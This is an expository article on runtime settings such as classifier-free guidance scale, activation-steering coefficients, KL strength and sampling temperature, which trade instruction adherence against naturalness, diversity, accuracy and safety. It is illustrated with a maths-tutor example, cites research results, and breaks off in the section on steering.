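# Runtime Settings That Trade Instruction-Following Against Quality, and Who Should Control Them

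## Runtime settings, adherence and quality

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material in answer to a prompt. Training fixes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an output. Runtime settings are other numbers that people can choose each time they run the trained model, to change its behaviour without retraining it. Four of them affect the balance between following an instruction and keeping the output good in other ways. The guidance scale pushes an image or text generator towards its prompt. The steering coefficient sets the size of a vector added to a model's internal activations. The KL strength is the weight of a penalty that keeps a model near its starting point during alignment training, and newer methods can adjust it afterwards. The sampling temperature controls how random the choice of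 the next word is.

Raising or lowering a runtime setting usually improves the output in one respect and worsens it in another. The right value therefore depends on what the output is for, and it is not obvious who should choose it.

A language model computes probabilities rather than a single reply. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, splits generation into two operations, repeated for every token (a word or a piece of one). The software first transforms the model's probabilities for the next token, then makes one random draw from the result. The paper compares this draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per candidate word, so that a word with probability 0.45 takes up 45 per cent of the line. Temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw. Most image generators use diffusion, which removes noise from a random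 start over many steps, and the guidance scale acts on each step. The outcome is again a distribution, this time over pictures.

Runtime settings don't change a model's weights. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a work on tutoring software, explains that temperature doesn't affect what the model knows, only how widely the software explores the model's existing distribution. A setting can make a rare answer common, but it can't add a fact that was missing from training.

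### Adherence and four kinds of quality

Adherence is how closely an output follows the prompt, the instruction or a target trait such as politeness. Quality is whatever else people want from the output, including at least four things. Naturalness, called fluency for text, is whether the output could pass for competent writing or a real photograph. Diversity is how much outputs vary across repeated runs of the same prompt. Accuracy is whether the content is right, including its faithfulness to any source material. Safety is whether the output avoids causing or assisting harm.

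A single runtime setting can move adherence and quality in opposite directions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that raising the guidance scale from 1 (no extra guidance) to 1.5 improved an image generator called DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27 on FID, a score of how closely a set of generated images matches a set of real ones, where lower is better. However, *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) notes that scales above 1 often reduce diversity and oversaturate the colours. In text, *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) describes an experiment in which a learned controller picked the guidance scale. When the controller tried stronger guidance, control over the text generally improved, while fluency and preservation of the original content gradually declined. Making a model safer can also make it less fluent.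 In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card at increasing levels of alignment. The model went from giving instructions to warning against it, and at the highest levels the warnings started to lose coherence.

Naturalness and accuracy are the easiest pair to confuse, because fluent text reads as if it were true. Aboulalaâ argues that nothing in a language model's training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a sentence is typical, not that it is correct. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) separates the two mathematically by maximising the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task passes a test, subject to a minimum of variety and a maximum of implausibility. Without the minimum on variety, the best strategy puts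 all its probability on one sequence, while maximising variety alone produces uniformly random tokens.

### The mixing formula

Suppose a maths tutor for schools is built on a language model, and its prompt includes an instruction to answer pupils with a guiding question and not the solution. For simplicity, suppose also that only three replies are possible: the full solution, the first step, or a guiding question. Without the instruction, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (the base distribution). With it, they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 (the target distribution). The instruction makes a guiding question more likely, but six replies in ten still give away too much.

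A single formula describes how to push further:

new probability ∝ target^w × base^(1 − w)

The sign ∝ means dividing the three results by their total so that they add up to 1. The formula returns the base when the mixing weight w is 0 and the target when w is 1. Above 1, the exponent on the base is negative, so the formula divides by the base, and each reply's probability rises or falls according to how far the instruction had already raised or lowered it. At w = 2, the three results are 0.3²/0.6 = 0.15, 0.3²/0.3 = 0.30 and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.60. Dividing them by their total, 2.05, gives the fourth row below.

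| Mixing weight w | Full solution | First step | Guiding question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 1 (target) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

As w rises, the probability of the instructed reply goes from 40 per cent to 94, and variety almost disappears. The full solution and the first step are equally likely at w = 1 but then diverge, because the instruction had halved the probability of the full solution and had not changed that of the first step. Whether 94 per cent is better than 78 is a question about teaching. A pupil who is still stuck after three guiding questions may need the first step, and at w = 3 that reply is very rare.

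Guidance fits this formula, with the model's prompted output as the target and its unprompted output as the base. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, describes the same three landmarks: at 0 the model ignores the prompt, at 1 it samples normally, and above 1 it also moves away from what it would have produced unprompted. Some papers report w and others the excess s = w − 1, so a published scale of 1 can mean either no extra guidance (w = 1) or a good deal of it (w = 2). In practice, an image generator applies the mixture at every noise level, and the resulting images do not follow the formula exactly. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a simplified case and found that strong guidance exaggerates the features of each kind of image while crowding the samples towards a single point. *Information-Theoretic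 Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows in a two-dimensional example that a strength of 5 makes the spread of samples too narrow and sends some of them into regions that are improbable under the original distribution.

KL strength also fits this form when applied at runtime. The base is the reference model from before alignment training, and the target is the aligned model. Liu and colleagues proved that ideal models aligned at different KL strengths are all mixtures of this form, differing only in w. Setting w = 2 therefore imitates a model trained with half the original penalty, without further training. Their method approximates the mixture token by token, because computing it exactly would require summing the probabilities of every possible reply, which is infeasible. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the idea to image generators.

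Temperature is simpler than mixing because it raises a single distribution to the power 1/T. The mixing formula reduces to this when the base is flat, with T = 1/w. *From Truncation to Commitment* (2026) explains that this kind of rescaling preserves the ranking of the candidates, including ties. Mixing can change the ranking. In the tutor example, a temperature of 0.5 on the target gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, with the tie intact. The same temperature on the base gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which nearly eliminates the guiding question. A low temperature strengthens whatever preference is already there, which is sometimes mistaken for making the model more obedient. Papagiannis and colleagues derive a formula that keeps the two operations separate. It multiplies the model's probabilities by a tilt towards answers likely to pass the test, then raises the product to the power 1/T.

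*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two more familiar ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes between input and output. Like prompting, steering is easy to undo. In the notation of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), the software replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some trait and α is the steering coefficient. The remaining layers then process the altered activation, so no simple formula links α to the final probabilities in a full-sized model. Steering also has no counterpart to w = 1, a value known in advance to produce a particular target distribution. It still involves a familiar trade-off, because the trait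 does not appear if the coefficient is too small and the model's performance collapses if it is too large.

### The frontier

Raising w above 1 always sacrifices something, but a better method might sacrifice less. The frontier is the best adherence achievable at each level of a given quality. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) derive this frontier for guidance in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*. They score adherence by the average log ratio of target to base probability across the outputs, which measures how much more probable the outputs are with the prompt than without it. They treat KL divergence from the target distribution, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, as lost naturalness.

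They prove that no distribution achieves more adherence for the same loss of quality than the one the mixing formula describes. They also prove that, for a small increase in adherence, the quality lost per unit of adherence gained equals s, which rises along the frontier. In the tutor example, going from w = 1 to w = 2 raises adherence by 0.68 and lowers quality by 0.31. Going from w = 2 to w = 3 raises adherence by only 0.27 and lowers quality by a further 0.38.

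Those steps are movements along the frontier. Suppose a cruder method also produces the guiding question 78 per cent of the time but swaps the other two shares, so that the full solution appears in 15 per cent of replies and the first step in 7. Its distance from the target is still 0.31, because those two replies are equally likely under the target, but its gain in adherence is 0.63 instead of 0.68. Correcting the method would therefore increase adherence without increasing the distance from the target, which changing w along the frontier cannot do.

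Real samplers have room for this kind of improvement. When Metzer and colleagues generated zebras with DiT-XL/2, ordinary guidance fell short of the frontier at every scale they plotted. An alternative, Adaptive Projected Guidance, did better on two recent FLUX.2 image models but made little difference on simpler ones. The curve also depends on the prompt. Goldfish became more recognisable with little departure from the model's normal output, while coral reefs had to move much further from it for a similar gain. A fixed scale therefore produces different amounts of adherence for different prompts.

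Diversity has to be measured separately. Metzer and colleagues define coverage as the share of the model's unprompted range that the output still spans, and they show that the logarithm of coverage falls by exactly the gain in adherence plus the cost. By that measure, the tutor keeps about 37 per cent of its w = 1 coverage at w = 2 and about 19 per cent at w = 3.

The theorem, which implies that every gain in adherence past w = 1 reduces naturalness, seems to conflict with the large improvement in FID score at 1.5. I think this is because the two use different measures. The theorem treats any departure from the model's own prompted output as a loss, while FID compares outputs with real images. A trained model only approximates real images, so a small departure may well bring its output closer to them. A frontier based on human ratings or a test of accuracy could also have a different shape,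 and quality might improve along it before getting worse.

### Four parties and three powers

The maths tutor involves four parties. The provider trains the model or serves it to others. The developer builds the tutoring application on top of the model. The deployer, here a school, uses the application under its own authority. The user is the pupil who types the questions. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Two organisations can also share a role, as when one company trains a model and another serves it.

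Existing interfaces provide roles for only some of these parties. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for programmers, distinguishes developer messages from user messages and gives the developer's instructions precedence. It lists no separate role for a deployer, so a school that wants the tutor to behave differently during an exam has to rely on whatever controls the developer has built.

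"Control" over a setting also combines three powers: choosing the default that applies when nobody sets a value, changing the value, and setting the limits within which others may change it. All three appear in the temperature entry of *Response Parameters*, documentation from Regolo, a company that serves models to developers. The default is 1.0, the permitted range is 0 to 2, and the sample request sets 0.7. Regolo chooses the default and the limits, and the developer who writes the request can change the value.

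The pattern can repeat further down. If the tutor's developer sends a temperature of 0.7 with every request, 0.7 is the school's default. The developer might give teachers a slider that runs from 0.3 to 0.9, and the school might lock it at 0.5 for exams or give pupils a narrower range. The temperature is a separate number in the request, so a pupil who types "be more creative" into the chat does not change it unless the developer has written code that allows this.

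## The guidance scale in image and text generators

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in stages. Its network is trained to estimate clean images from real images with varying amounts of random noise added. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it a little way towards the network's latest estimate of a clean picture, typically for a few dozen steps. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) describes how sampling first drifts towards the average of the training data, then settles coarse features, then fine ones.

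The prompt is an extra input to every estimate. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) note in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* that images sampled with this input but without guidance tend to have low quality and match the prompt loosely. Guidance is the standard remedy for both.

### How classifier-free guidance works

Guidance originally used a second network. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier to recognise objects in noisy images, then adjusted each sampling step to raise the classifier's confidence in the requested class. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) identifies two drawbacks. The method requires training an extra network on noisy images, and following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which fools a classifier without making the picture more like the object. The textbook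 *Generative Models* (2026) adds that a classifier may label an image correctly while ignoring most of it. Ho and Salimans achieved a similar effect using only the diffusion model.

Ho and Salimans's method needs one change to training. The software blanks the prompt in a random share of the examples, so a single network learns to make estimates with and without a prompt. When they tried shares of 10, 20 and 50 per cent, the two lower shares worked about equally well and 50 per cent was consistently worse, so the unprompted task needs only a small part of the network's capacity.

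At each sampling step, the software then runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the prompt and once with the blank, and extrapolates from one estimate through the other:

guided estimate = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

Suppose that, for one pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the unprompted estimate is 0.5 and the prompted estimate is 0.6. A scale of w = 1 gives the prompted estimate, 0.6. A scale of w = 4 gives 0.9, and w = 7.5 gives 1.25, which is brighter than white. Real samplers partly correct this at later steps, but the example shows why strong guidance produces glaring colours.

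The same rule is often written as the prompted estimate plus s times the difference, where s = w − 1. Ho and Salimans use the letter w for s. The values below use the convention of Sadat and colleagues, in which w = 1 means unguided sampling.

Running the network twice per step roughly doubles the computation. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compensate, their best FID (lower is better) was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 of a competing method that used a classifier.

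### The first measurements

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 images at each of many scales, using class labels from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Besides FID, they reported the Inception score, which rises when an image classifier recognises the images confidently and finds many classes among them. The table shows some of their results for two image sizes, in pixels.

| s | w | FID, 64×64 | Inception score, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 | Inception score, 128×128 |
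| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

FID is best with very little guidance, at w = 1.1 for the small images and 1.3 for the larger ones, and then gets steadily worse. (The paper's text describes FID as decreasing over this range, but its tables show it increasing.) The Inception score rises throughout. For the larger images, FID at w = 2 is close to its unguided value even though the Inception score has more than tripled. This is probably because FID penalises unguided images for poor individual quality and strongly guided images, though clear, for being too alike.

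Ho and Salimans saw the loss of variety in their generated images and warned that it could cause harm in deployed systems where some kinds of data are already underrepresented. Their strongly guided samples also had saturated colours.

Guidance raises the Inception score partly because it favours images that are easy to classify, which the score rewards. In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove that, for a broad class of distributions, guidance lowers the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that an image belongs to the requested class. The value of 1/p is 100 for an image with p = 0.01 and about 1.1 for one with p = 0.9, so the least recognisable images dominate the average. Guidance could therefore lower the average mostly by removing failures, while doing little for images that were already clear.

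### The price of adherence

The frontier that Metzer and colleagues derived puts these trade-offs on a common scale, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Compared with ordinary prompted sampling, the gain in alignment is the rise in the average log ratio, and the loss in perceptual quality is the KL divergence.

Two bell curves illustrate the result. The prompted outputs have mean 1 and variance 1, and the unprompted outputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The log ratio at a point x is x − ½, so points further to the right are more typical of the prompt. Combining the two curves at scale w = 1 + s gives another bell curve with variance 1 and mean 1 + s. The average log ratio rises by s, which is the gain. The loss is the KL divergence from the prompted curve. For two bell curves of variance 1, this is half the squared distance between their means, or s²/2.

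At s = 1, the gain is 1 and the cost is 0.5. At s = 6.5 (w = 7.5, long a common setting for Stable Diffusion), the gain is 6.5 and the cost is about 21. At that setting, ordinary prompted sampling would land beyond the centre of the guided curve less than once in ten billion draws. Doubling s doubles the gain but quadruples the cost, because the marginal cost of adherence equals s and so rises with it.

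The same rate of trade-off applies to other distributions, so the trade-off curve is always convex (it bends upwards). How quickly it steepens depends on how much the log ratio still varies between outputs. Once nearly all the outputs are equally typical of the prompt, there is little left to select from, and the curve steepens quickly with further gains.

The guided bell curve moves without getting narrower only because the two original curves are equally wide. Unprompted outputs normally vary more than prompted ones. If the unprompted variance is 2 and everything else stays the same, s = 1 moves the mean from 1 to just 1.33 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.67. People see this kind of narrowing as a loss of diversity in guided images.

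The theorem mainly assumes that the two estimates are exact averages for two fixed distributions of clean images, which is only approximately true of trained networks. It also makes technical assumptions, such as that the relevant quantities are finite and that the two distributions become indistinguishable in pure noise. "Alignment" here means the network's own log ratio, which may not match a person's opinion of whether the picture fits the prompt.

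Metzer and colleagues therefore compared both measures with outside evidence. Using the log ratio, they assigned real photographs to the correct one of ten ImageNet classes up to 91 per cent of the time. To check the measure of change, they used a separate vision network to measure the distance between guided and unguided images. That distance grew at every increase in scale for all 100 classes they tested on DiT-XL/2 and for 28 of 30 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. These checks support the two measures as indicators of content and of change, but they don't establish that people would dislike the change.

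#### Where ordinary samplers fall short

Ordinary samplers miss the frontier because the mixed distribution at one noise level is generally not a noisier version of the mixed distribution at the next, so the steps together don't produce the intended result. For zebras on DiT-XL/2 at s = 2, Metzer and colleagues report a loss of at least 10.1 nats for the sampler, compared with 3.9 for the ideal distribution at the same gain. At s = 4, the loss is at least 43 nats for the sampler and 11 for the ideal distribution. More than half of the sampler's loss at these scales was therefore avoidable in principle.

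All ten classes in this comparison showed a shortfall at scales up to s = 2. At s = 4, the estimates for volcanoes, coral reefs and football helmets were too imprecise to show how much of the apparent gap was real. Because small errors in the network distort the figures at lower noise, the measurements stop at a fairly high noise level, where the subject of a picture is partly settled but the fine detail isn't. When the team extended the analysis to lower noise for four classes, the gap changed in size but remained.

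The trade-off varies between prompts in ways that are hard to predict. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, "a dog in space" gained more from guidance than "a dog" for the same loss in quality, perhaps because an unusual scene leaves more room for improvement. Adding detail to a prompt had no consistent effect. Longer descriptions of a zebra generally gained more on FLUX.2 but mostly less on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guidance also reduced diversity faster for some prompts than for others. On FLUX.2, every corgi in space had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy at w = 6.25, while pictures of houses still differed in building and framing at w = 13.

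### Why guided images often look better

Moderate guidance can improve a picture despite its drawbacks only because it corrects errors in the distribution the model has learned for the prompt. In a one-dimensional case that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues studied, with ideal estimates in place of a trained network, guidance was "strictly harmful".

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, explain where those errors come from. Training heavily penalises a model for giving a real image almost no probability, so the model spreads its probability widely, including over regions where it has seen too few examples to draw well. Sampling from those regions produces strange or broken pictures. The unprompted estimate is worse than the prompted one because it has to cover every subject and usually gets a small share of the training. EDM2-S, an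 ImageNet model, had an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them. The two estimates tend to differ most where both fit badly, and moving away from the unprompted one usually leads back towards realistic images.

The bell curves can show this too. Suppose real images matching the prompt have mean 1 and variance 1, but the model has learned a prompted curve that is too wide, with variance 2. Its unprompted curve has mean 0 and variance 4.

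| w | Mean | Variance | KL divergence from the model's prompted curve | KL divergence from the real curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The divergence from the model's own curve rises at every step, as the theorem implies. The divergence from reality falls by about half at w = 2 and then rises again, much like the FID scores that Ho and Salimans measured. At w = 3, guidance has corrected the width exactly but moved the mean too far. Ordinary guidance corrects errors and exaggerates the prompt, and a single number controls both.

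The best scale therefore depends partly on how good the model is. A model that fitted the real data perfectly would gain no naturalness from guidance, though someone might still accept its drawbacks to make the output follow the prompt more closely.

### Methods that improve the balance

A new sampling method can't go beyond the frontier, but it can reduce the avoidable part of the loss or move outputs closer to real images.

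**Guidance at middle noise levels.** Samplers usually apply the same guidance scale at every step. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that at high noise levels, before the layout is settled, guidance pushes the results for each prompt towards a handful of "template images". At middle levels it makes features crisper, and near the end it has little effect. They therefore applied guidance only at middle noise levels. With EDM2-XXL, a large ImageNet model, this improved FID from 1.81 to 1.40, with guidance active in 6 of the 32 steps. The best scale rose from 1.2 to 2.0, and skipping the second estimate in the other steps saved computation.

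Most of the improvement came from recall, the share of the real images' variety that the outputs cover. Precision, the share of outputs that resemble real images, barely changed. Much of the diversity loss from ordinary guidance therefore comes from applying it at the wrong times. However, the new method requires choosing three numbers instead of one, and the best values depend on the measure used. A second measure of image quality favoured a noisier interval and a scale of 2.9.

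Karras and colleagues introduced autoguidance, which replaces the unprompted estimate with one from a smaller, less trained version of the same model, given the same prompt. In the bell-curve example, the replacement estimate would have mean 1 instead of 0, so w = 3 would correct the width without moving the mean, reproducing the real curve exactly. On ImageNet, autoguidance set record FIDs of 1.01 at 64×64 pixels and 1.25 at 512×512.

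A controlled test supports their explanation. Karras and colleagues damaged a good model by randomly disabling 5 per cent of its internal units, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. They then guided it with a copy that had 10 per cent disabled and an FID of 15.00. At w = 2.25, the combination had an FID of 2.55, as good as the undamaged model. But the two models must have the same kind of flaw, so that the weaker one exaggerates the stronger one's errors.

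Autoguidance is good evidence that better-looking images don't have to be less varied. It is weaker evidence about adherence, because both estimates use the same prompt, so the difference between them does little to strengthen the prompt's effect. It also requires keeping a second, worse model, which is inconvenient. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes avoiding this by using a single network, which makes its normal estimate and then a degraded one with some of its units randomly switched off.

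Adaptive Projected Guidance, a method by Sadat and colleagues, divides the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates into two parts. Adding the part parallel to the prompted estimate only scales that estimate, like turning up the contrast. If this part is 5 per cent as large as the estimate, the multiplier is 1.15 at w = 4 and 1.70 at w = 15. The other part, at right angles to the estimate, changes the content. The method shrinks the parallel part, limits the size of each update and reduces its overlap with earlier updates.

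For DiT-XL/2 at w = 4, FID improved from 19.14 to 9.34 and recall rose from 0.35 to 0.56, while precision fell from 0.92 to 0.89. For Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, average colour saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but FID improved only from 26.29 to 25.35. Ordinary guidance already does badly at these scales, so the comparisons show how much damage the method prevents, but not how it compares with ordinary guidance at a well-chosen scale.

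Metzer and colleagues compare the methods more fairly by matching their cost. On six ImageNet classes, the projected method's gain over ordinary guidance ranged from −15 to +19 per cent, averaging about 5, and on three FLUX.2 prompts it was roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Oversaturation therefore looks like a largely avoidable side effect of how samplers apply guidance, though avoiding it doesn't always improve adherence. It also occurs with bases other than unprompted ones. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), images made with autoguidance became oversaturated above about w = 2, and the parallel part accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of the size of the update. Projection raised the usable scale to between 2.5 and 3.

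Every image starts from random noise, and some starting points lead to much the same picture. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (Li, Liu and Kawaguchi, 2026) measured how far apart the model's estimates with and without the prompt were at the first step. Across 1,000 prompts, a larger distance went with less variety in the finished images (a rank correlation of −0.4). The paper's method adjusts the starting noise to reduce that distance and adds a little randomness so that different starts don't converge. One adjustment takes about 3 per cent more time.

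On Stable Diffusion 1.4, recall rose from 0.503 to 0.569 and FID improved slightly, from 16.70 to 16.16, while precision fell from 0.833 to 0.825. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a measure of how well images match their prompts was almost unchanged, at 34.01 compared with 34.04. Some of the diversity loss therefore depends on where sampling begins, and it can be recovered with very little loss of adherence. However, raising the method's strength setting from 0 to 1 increased recall from 0.500 to 0.607 but lowered precision from 0.839 to 0.807.

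Li and colleagues also combined their method with guidance limited to middle noise levels. Recall rose further, from 0.564 to 0.576, but FID worsened from 15.53 to 15.88. This gain in recall was much smaller than the gain from diverse starting noise alone, which suggests that the two methods recover some of the same lost variety.

### Guidance for text

Language models can use the same arithmetic. The software computes two lists of probabilities for the next token, one with the prompt and one without, combines them using the mixing formula and draws a token from the result. The model doesn't need training with blanked prompts, because it can continue a text from any starting point. Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, tried this on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, all now several generations old. They reported improvements in question answering,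 reasoning, coding and translation, comparable to those from doubling the size of the model.

Users of image generators can replace the empty base prompt with a negative prompt, which describes what to avoid. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues give "nudity" as a common example. The software then extrapolates away from the negative prompt's estimate. Sanchez and colleagues adapted the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions a chat assistant receives before the user's message. Their base was the default system prompt of an assistant called GPT4All, and their target was an edited version asking for a particular kind of reply. At w = 3, human raters judged that the guided reply followed the system prompt better than the ordinary one 75 per cent of the time, and found it no less relevant to the user's question.

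In the maths tutor, both versions would contain the pupil's question, but only the target would contain the instruction to reply with a guiding question. Guidance would strengthen that instruction without exaggerating the wording of the pupil's question. A developer could therefore strengthen one rule without changing the effect of the others in the system prompt. Rewriting the prompt in more emphatic language doesn't reliably do this.

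Strong guidance can also damage text in a way that has no close parallel in the bell curves. Suppose the tutor's next token could be "Which", with a prompted probability of 0.4 and an unprompted probability of 0.1, or a stray symbol, with probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.000001. In ordinary sampling, "Which" is a thousand times more likely than the symbol. At w = 2 it is only ten times more likely, and at w = 3 the symbol is ten times more likely than "Which". This happens because the instruction multiplied the symbol's probability by 400, and guidance amplifies that ratio even though estimates for such rare tokens are unreliable. One protection is to exclude any token whose prompted probability is below a minimum before mixing.

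Errors of this kind can accumulate because each token becomes part of the input for the next. They may be one reason *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* reported a decline in fluency at stronger scales. Token-by-token guidance also doesn't account for how the sentence will continue, so it can favour an opening that fits the instruction but leads to a poor reply.

At each step, text guidance requires the probabilities of all the plausible next tokens from two runs of the model. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can get these probabilities. A developer who receives only finished text from a provider can use guidance only if the provider builds it into the service.

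## Steering coefficients in language models

Steering changes the activations that produce a language model's output probabilities, whereas guidance changes the probabilities directly. A language model is a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model used in many steering experiments, has 32. At each layer, every token in the text has an activation, a list of numbers (4,096 in this model) that the next layer takes as input and adds to. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the points for texts with a trait such as politeness often lie in a consistent direction from the points for texts without it. Moving the activations in that direction makes the trait more likely in what the model writes next.

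### Making a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector is to subtract one average from another. To make a vector for joy, Taimeskhanov and colleagues generated 500 joyful texts and 500 comparison texts, which either expressed the opposite or came from an empty prompt. They ran both sets through the model, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the comparison average from the joyful average. Features the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar, mostly cancel out. Any other difference stays in the vector, so if the joyful texts are also more informal, steering the model towards joy will make its output more informal too.

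A developer could make a vector for the maths tutor from replies that guide the pupil and replies that give the solution. This needn't take much data. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used 200 examples per behaviour, made by pairing 20 questions with each of ten prompts, five that encouraged the behaviour and five that discouraged it.

The other common source of vectors is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to a recognisable subject. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gives the earlier example of a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up, the model talked about the bridge.

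Finding the feature for a trait doesn't require collecting examples of that trait, but someone has to work out what each feature means. Dictionaries have thousands or millions of entries, so another language model usually writes the labels, based on the texts that activate each feature. A label therefore describes what activates the feature, and steering with it may do something else. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that was labelled "references to coffee" but also responded to the first letters of "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket".

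### What the coefficient measures

In the steering formula, h + αv, the size of the change is α multiplied by the length of v, so α alone does not determine it. Suppose a typical activation has length 20 and v has length 2. A coefficient of 5 then adds a vector half as long as the activation. Rescaling v to length 1 makes the same coefficient add a vector a quarter as long as the activation. The effect also depends on the layer, because typical activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow roughly in proportion to the layer number. The same added vector is therefore about half as large relative to the activation at layer 20 as at layer 10.

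One remedy is to set the added vector's length relative to that of a typical activation. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) scales v to the average activation length before multiplying it by the strength. Adding v at right angles to an activation of average length then turns the activation by 45 degrees at a strength of 1 and by about 27 degrees at 0.5. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), α = 1 instead moves an activation by the distance between the average activation for responses with the trait and the average for responses without it.

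Neither unit gives a value that works everywhere. For a feature representing the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B, the useful range is narrow and lies near half the typical activation length. Well below that range, the replies don't mention the tower, and well above it they turn into repeated letters. The best value also depends on the question. When asked "Who are you?", the model answers as a large metal structure at a raw coefficient of 8 and produces gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it shows no obvious effect at 8 and mentions the tower at 11. By contrast, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that their steering vectors often had to be at least as long as the activations.

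### How the effect changes with the dose

Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing and pirate talk to deception and impersonations of Marie Curie. They steered the model at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 on the target trait, on coherence and on relevance to the question.

For most behaviours, the trait strengthened as the coefficient increased, peaked at a low or moderate value, and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Past the peak, lowering the coefficient improves both adherence and quality, so no coefficient above the peak is a sensible compromise. The peak varied between behaviours, and a minority, mostly formatting behaviours, benefited from stronger steering.

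The location of the peak is hard to predict without testing different coefficients. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how well a vector steered and how far apart its positive and negative examples were. For a vegan persona, however, vectors made from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed.

Anthropic's earlier experiment measured the accuracy of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. The team steered 29 features related to social bias and political views, with factors from −20 to 20, and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and dropped sharply beyond that range. A second exam, on medical research, gave similar results.

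Ronge and colleagues object that a range can look safe because steering does very little within it. This is fair criticism of using MMLU scores alone, but some features clearly had effects between −5 and 5. For example, turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. The objection is stronger for a feature about immigration, which changed answers on that subject by only 3.9 per cent.

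Steering within the same range also had side effects that MMLU could not detect. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, far more than the immigration feature did. A feature for considering multiple perspectives, however, reduced bias in all nine categories tested without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. In a small comparison, Anthropic found that prompts had side effects of a similar size, so these problems may not be unique to steering.

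### Why strong steering fails

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the dose-response curve using a simplified language model, which turns an activation into next-token probabilities in a single step and has learned its training data perfectly. In this model, steering with a difference of averages has the effect

new probability ∝ current probability × (positive / negative)^α

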